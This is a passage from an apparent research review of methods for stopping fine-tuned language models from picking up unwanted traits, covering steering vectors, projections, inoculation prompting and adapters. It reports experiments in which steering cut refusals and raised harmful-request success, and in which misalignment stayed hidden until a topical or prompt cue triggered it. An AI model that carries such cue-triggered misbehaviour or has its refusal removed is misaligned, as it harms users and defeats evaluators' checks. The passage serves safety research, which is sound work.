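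Another hallucination vector has the opposite relationship to refusal. In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) found theirs by training a rank-1 adapter on wrong answers to TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Subtracting the vector from Llama-3-8B-Instruct at a strength of 3 raised accuracy on the test from 14.4% to 20.2%, but also raised the success rate of harmful requests from 0.8% to 27.9%. This direction therefore seems to point towards refusal, and adding it during training might leave a model less safe. The difference between the two vectors may come from the data, since repeating a popular myth differs from inventing an answer to avoid saying "I don't know".

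Mahmoud and colleagues traced part of the link to attention heads, the components of a layer that move information between token positions. Some heads contributed to both hallucination and refusal. When they disabled the 20 heads with the greatest overlap, harmful requests succeeded much more often.

Overlap doesn't explain everything, though. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) found that in Llama-3.1-8B, a trait vector's alignment with refusal helped explain its effect on safety. Surprisingly, the conscientiousness vector pointed furthest from refusal in that model. The paper does not present this as a general rule across models.

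In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) found that adding a vector for a compliant persona at layer 20 cut Llama's refusals from 97% to 2%, even though the vector overlapped little with the model's refusal direction (cosine −0.18). More than half of the steered answers were broken or only partly harmful, so the model did not simply become obedient. Deleting the persona direction at layer 22 brought refusals back to 86%, while deleting a random direction there had no effect. The researchers put more weight on a deletion at layer 20, which restored 97% of refusals, but that deletion mostly undoes the addition at the same layer. The layer-22 result is better evidence for their view that the persona affects whether later layers act on a refusal signal the model has already computed.

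Li, Fastowski and colleagues subtracted the refusal component from trait vectors at inference, which reduced the vectors' effect on attacks by only about 15 to 25% in the five larger models. They suggest that refusal occupies more than one direction, or that later layers recreate the part they removed. If they are right, subtracting the component before training would not make a trait vector safe. For now, the more reliable check is to test the finished model on both harmful and harmless requests, using several benchmarks.

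There appears to be no similar audit of CAFT. Its projection might even protect refusal where the deleted directions overlap with those used for refusal, because no gradient reaches the deleted directions. But the model could still learn to refuse less in other ways.

### Misalignment that needs a cue

A model that passes a broad set of tests may still misbehave in contexts that the tests leave out. In conditional misalignment, the trait is absent in standard tests but returns in contexts that resemble the training data. Dubiński and colleagues found it after each of three common remedies, including mixing insecure code with ordinary chat.

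In their simplest demonstration, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes and contained poison. The rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual general questions, and its score on TruthfulQA did not fall. When the researchers gave three of those questions a nautical theme, between 1.4% and 8.7% of answers were misaligned. The misaligned answers went beyond bad recipes, so the model had learned a broader trait and tied it to a topic.

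Further training on good data reduced misalignment but didn't remove it. A model trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of ordinary chat had a misalignment rate close to zero on the standard questions. When the prompt resembled a coding task, the rate was 0.41%, about ten times the rate without that cue.

Inoculation prompting left a different kind of cue. Dubiński's group trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a prompt asking it to be malicious. The trained model seemed well behaved without a system prompt, but several harmless system prompts, including some that asked for honesty, made it misaligned. The same prompts did not misalign the original model or one trained on secure code.

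In another experiment, GPT-4.1 learned facts that matched Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the model said it was Hitler 31% of the time when a formatting cue from the training data was present. Training with an inoculation prompt cut this rate to zero or nearly zero in most runs, but adding the prompt back at test time raised it to almost 100%. Even prompts with the opposite meaning often brought the persona back, although the rates varied widely between runs. A second inoculation prompt worked much better, and only very similar wording brought the persona back. The risk therefore depends a good deal on which inoculation prompt a developer chooses.

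These experiments mostly trained models on answers they had not written, whereas reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts. To imitate reinforcement learning, Dubiński and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write obviously false trivia answers under an inoculation prompt, then trained it on those answers. Restoring the exact prompt produced misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when Qwen3-32B had written the training answers. Looser variants of the prompt produced none. In a related test, training Qwen3-32B on its own answers did not substantially help, so developers can't rely on reinforcement learning to solve the problem.

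### Suppression or a change of context?

Conditional misalignment also makes experiments harder to interpret. Riché and Warncke argue in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* that a difference between training and testing can look like suppression. A model can tie what it learns to any sentence that begins every training example, so testing without that sentence may give low scores even if the sentence is unrelated to the trait.

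Their experiments on emergent misalignment support this. Training on insecure code with an irrelevant system prompt significantly reduced broad misalignment. So did training with one neutral system prompt and testing with another. When they kept rewording the inoculation prompt while training on examples of reward hacking, it lost most of its protective effect.

That last result has two possible explanations. Rewording removes a fixed cue that the model could tie the trait to, but it may also weaken the genuine effect of supplying the trait. Riché and Warncke say they can't separate the two, but they still think inoculation prompting mostly works as intended when it works well. They used one training run per condition and fairly weak models.

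A better experiment would include a model trained with an irrelevant prompt. It could also use three different neutral prompts, one for ordinary training, one for training with the intervention and one for testing, so that both models are tested with a prompt they weren't trained on.

### When the intervention is a vector or a projection

A steering vector is also present in every training example and absent at deployment. Random vectors serve as controls for this difference, as irrelevant prompts do. Grant and colleagues' random vector and Nadaf's random projections left almost all of the unwanted trait in place, so removing something that was present in training doesn't by itself hide much of the trait.

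A vector for the trait itself could still become a cue. The model might learn to be malicious when its activations score highly along that vector. Text can produce such a score because researchers build the vector from responses to prompts. A projection is harder to recreate with text because it set the score along every deleted direction to exactly zero during training.

Neither method changes the words in the training examples, so a model could also learn to associate any remaining malice with those words. After training on insecure code, for example, it might behave badly only when a prompt mentions code. BLOCK-EM has nothing to switch off at deployment, but it has this problem too, and misalignment also returns under long training.

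Riché and colleagues ran the most direct tests. They searched for "surprising backdoors", prompts that bring out the unwanted trait without asking for it. In three of their nine setups, they gave the finished models system prompts that negated the inoculation prompt, copied its sentence structure, shared some of its keywords, or mentioned the subject of the training data. They used unrelated prompts and no prompt as baselines.

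Some prompts bring out a trait even in the original model. The researchers therefore define the strength of a backdoor as

strength = (U_trained with probe − U_trained with neutral prompt) − (U_original with probe − U_original with neutral prompt)

where U is the rate of the unwanted trait and the probe is the prompt under test. If a probe raises the rate from 5% to 30% in the trained model and from 2% to 10% in the original, the strength is 25 − 8 = 17 percentage points.

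Models trained with inoculation prompting showed the trait under all four kinds of prompt. The basic inoculation adapter added no backdoors that the researchers could find. The gated version added a few weak ones, and the complementary-gated version added clear ones in two setups, though these were much weaker than those from inoculation prompting.

The researchers argue that an adapter can't act as a trigger once the developer has removed it. Their own results show that removal doesn't guarantee this, because the developer also removes the complementary-gated adapter and its gates. The gates may be the cause, since they respond to the text, so what the task adapter learns can differ from one context to another. A steering vector with a fixed coefficient is more like the basic adapter, which applies equally to every token.

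They also tested preventative steering and CAFT, with more kinds of prompt and two additional setups, and report that the "conclusions are similar". They plot these results without giving rates, and discuss only prompting and the basic adapter. The remark is therefore weak evidence that steering and CAFT leave fewer backdoors than prompting does, and it doesn't show whether either leaves as few as the basic adapter.

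No method protected against prompts that openly asked for the trait. These prompts elicited it after inoculation prompting, after training with any of the adapters and, to a lesser extent, after training on clean data. The researchers suspect that any fine-tuning makes a model somewhat less likely to refuse, much as Tang's group found.

Riché's group also had an AI auditor hold 20 conversations with each of several models to look for prompts that drew out harmful behaviour, because handwritten prompts might miss some triggers. They pooled the most effective prompts and tried them on every model. On these prompts, the models trained with the basic or gated adapter were not significantly more misaligned than the original model. The researchers call this weak evidence, and the audit did not include steering or CAFT.

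Most of the strongest results for vectors and projections come from standard questions. For instance, we can't tell from Nadaf's 0.0% after training on financial advice how the model would answer in a conversation about investments that was closer to the training data, except on the narrow measure of reckless advice.

Switching the intervention back on at test time would help show what a model learned. If Nadaf's model gave reckless advice again with the projection in place, it had learned to do so only under the projection. If it didn't, it had probably never learned to give that advice. The same test could show whether Grant and colleagues' strongly steered models failed to learn to write in capitals or learned to do so only when the vector was present.

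Some changes may be detectable without knowing the cue. Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, asked a version of GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code who it was. It answered normally until they added an instruction that resembled the training data, which made its answers inconsistent. Even without that instruction, its accuracy at telling its own summaries from another model's had dropped to roughly chance.
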